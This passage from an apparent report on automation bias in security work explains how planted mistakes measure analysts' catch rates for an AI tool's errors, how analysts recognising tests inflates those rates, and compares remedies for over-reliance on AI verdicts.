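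The planted mistakes may not be a fair sample, however, because people tend to invent mistakes they can easily think of, while the software's real mistakes may be stranger or subtler. Suppose 60% of the real mistakes are of a subtle kind that analysts catch only 20% of the time, and the rest resemble the planted ones, which analysts catch 70% of the time. The true catch rate is then 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 20%, or 40%. Building the planted cases from mistakes the tool has actually made would reduce this problem, although it would still leave out any kind of mistake nobody has discovered.

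Staff may also learn to recognise the tests. A replayed attack might involve a computer that the company no longer owns, or have no matching records in the other logs. Fake phishing emails may all link to the same training company. The tests might arrive at the end of each quarter, or one analyst might spot the first and warn the others. Analysts who recognise a test will catch it even if they treat ordinary alerts carelessly. The table shows how this changes what 35 catches mean.

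| Planted mistakes that analysts recognise as tests | Caught among the rest | Catch rate for mistakes they don't recognise as tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35 of 50 | 70% |
| 10 | 25 of 40 | 63% |
| 20 | 15 of 30 | 50% |

If analysts recognised 20 of the tests, the 14 real mistakes they caught would be about half the total, and they would have missed another 14. To check for this, the manager could afterwards show analysts a mix of test and real cases and ask which they took for tests. A catch rate that rises each time the manager reuses a template, but falls back when a new one appears, would also suggest that analysts recognise the tests. Varying the timing and giving different analysts different cases would make the tests harder to recognise.

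Analysts who suspect a test may also check everything more carefully for a while, which improves their work but makes the test a misleading measure of how they usually perform. Frequent tests with immediate feedback are better for training. For measurement, a manager would do better with rarer tests that use fresh material and that analysts hear about only after the measurement period ends. Using the results to punish people would undermine both training and measurement, since it would give analysts a reason to warn each other about tests.

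### How the remedies compare

| Remedy | Effect it targets | Evidence that it works | Tested in security work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability for accuracy | Omission and commission errors | Mixed: it helped in a 181-person experiment but not among pilots | Apparently not |
| Second person watching the same screen | Omission and commission errors | Poor: pairs did no better than individuals | Apparently not |
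| Order or prompt to verify | Commission errors | Poor: no reliable effect in one student experiment | Apparently not |
| Briefing on both kinds of error | Omission and commission errors | Limited: a third fewer commission errors among students, but no fewer omission errors | Apparently not |
| Training in which the aid fails | Complacency, and the kind of error that trainees see | Moderate: large effects in small student experiments | Apparently not |
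| Confidence value for each verdict | Following wrong advice | Moderate: fewer stalls among 30 flight instructors | Only in a simulation without analysts |
| Explanations | Commission errors | Mixed: they help when checking is easy and can otherwise increase deference | In Bono's trial, but only together with verdicts |
| Deciding before seeing the AI's answer | Commission errors, and omission errors if people review every case | Moderate: better than explanations in some experiments, no benefit in another | Apparently not |
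| Making it easier to overrule the AI | Accepting wrong output | Good that effort matters, but less effort also brings more false alarms | Apparently not |
| Planted mistakes | Complacency and misses of rare threats | Good as a measurement, indirect as a remedy | As a measurement, in Bono's trial and Anthropic's test of permission prompts |
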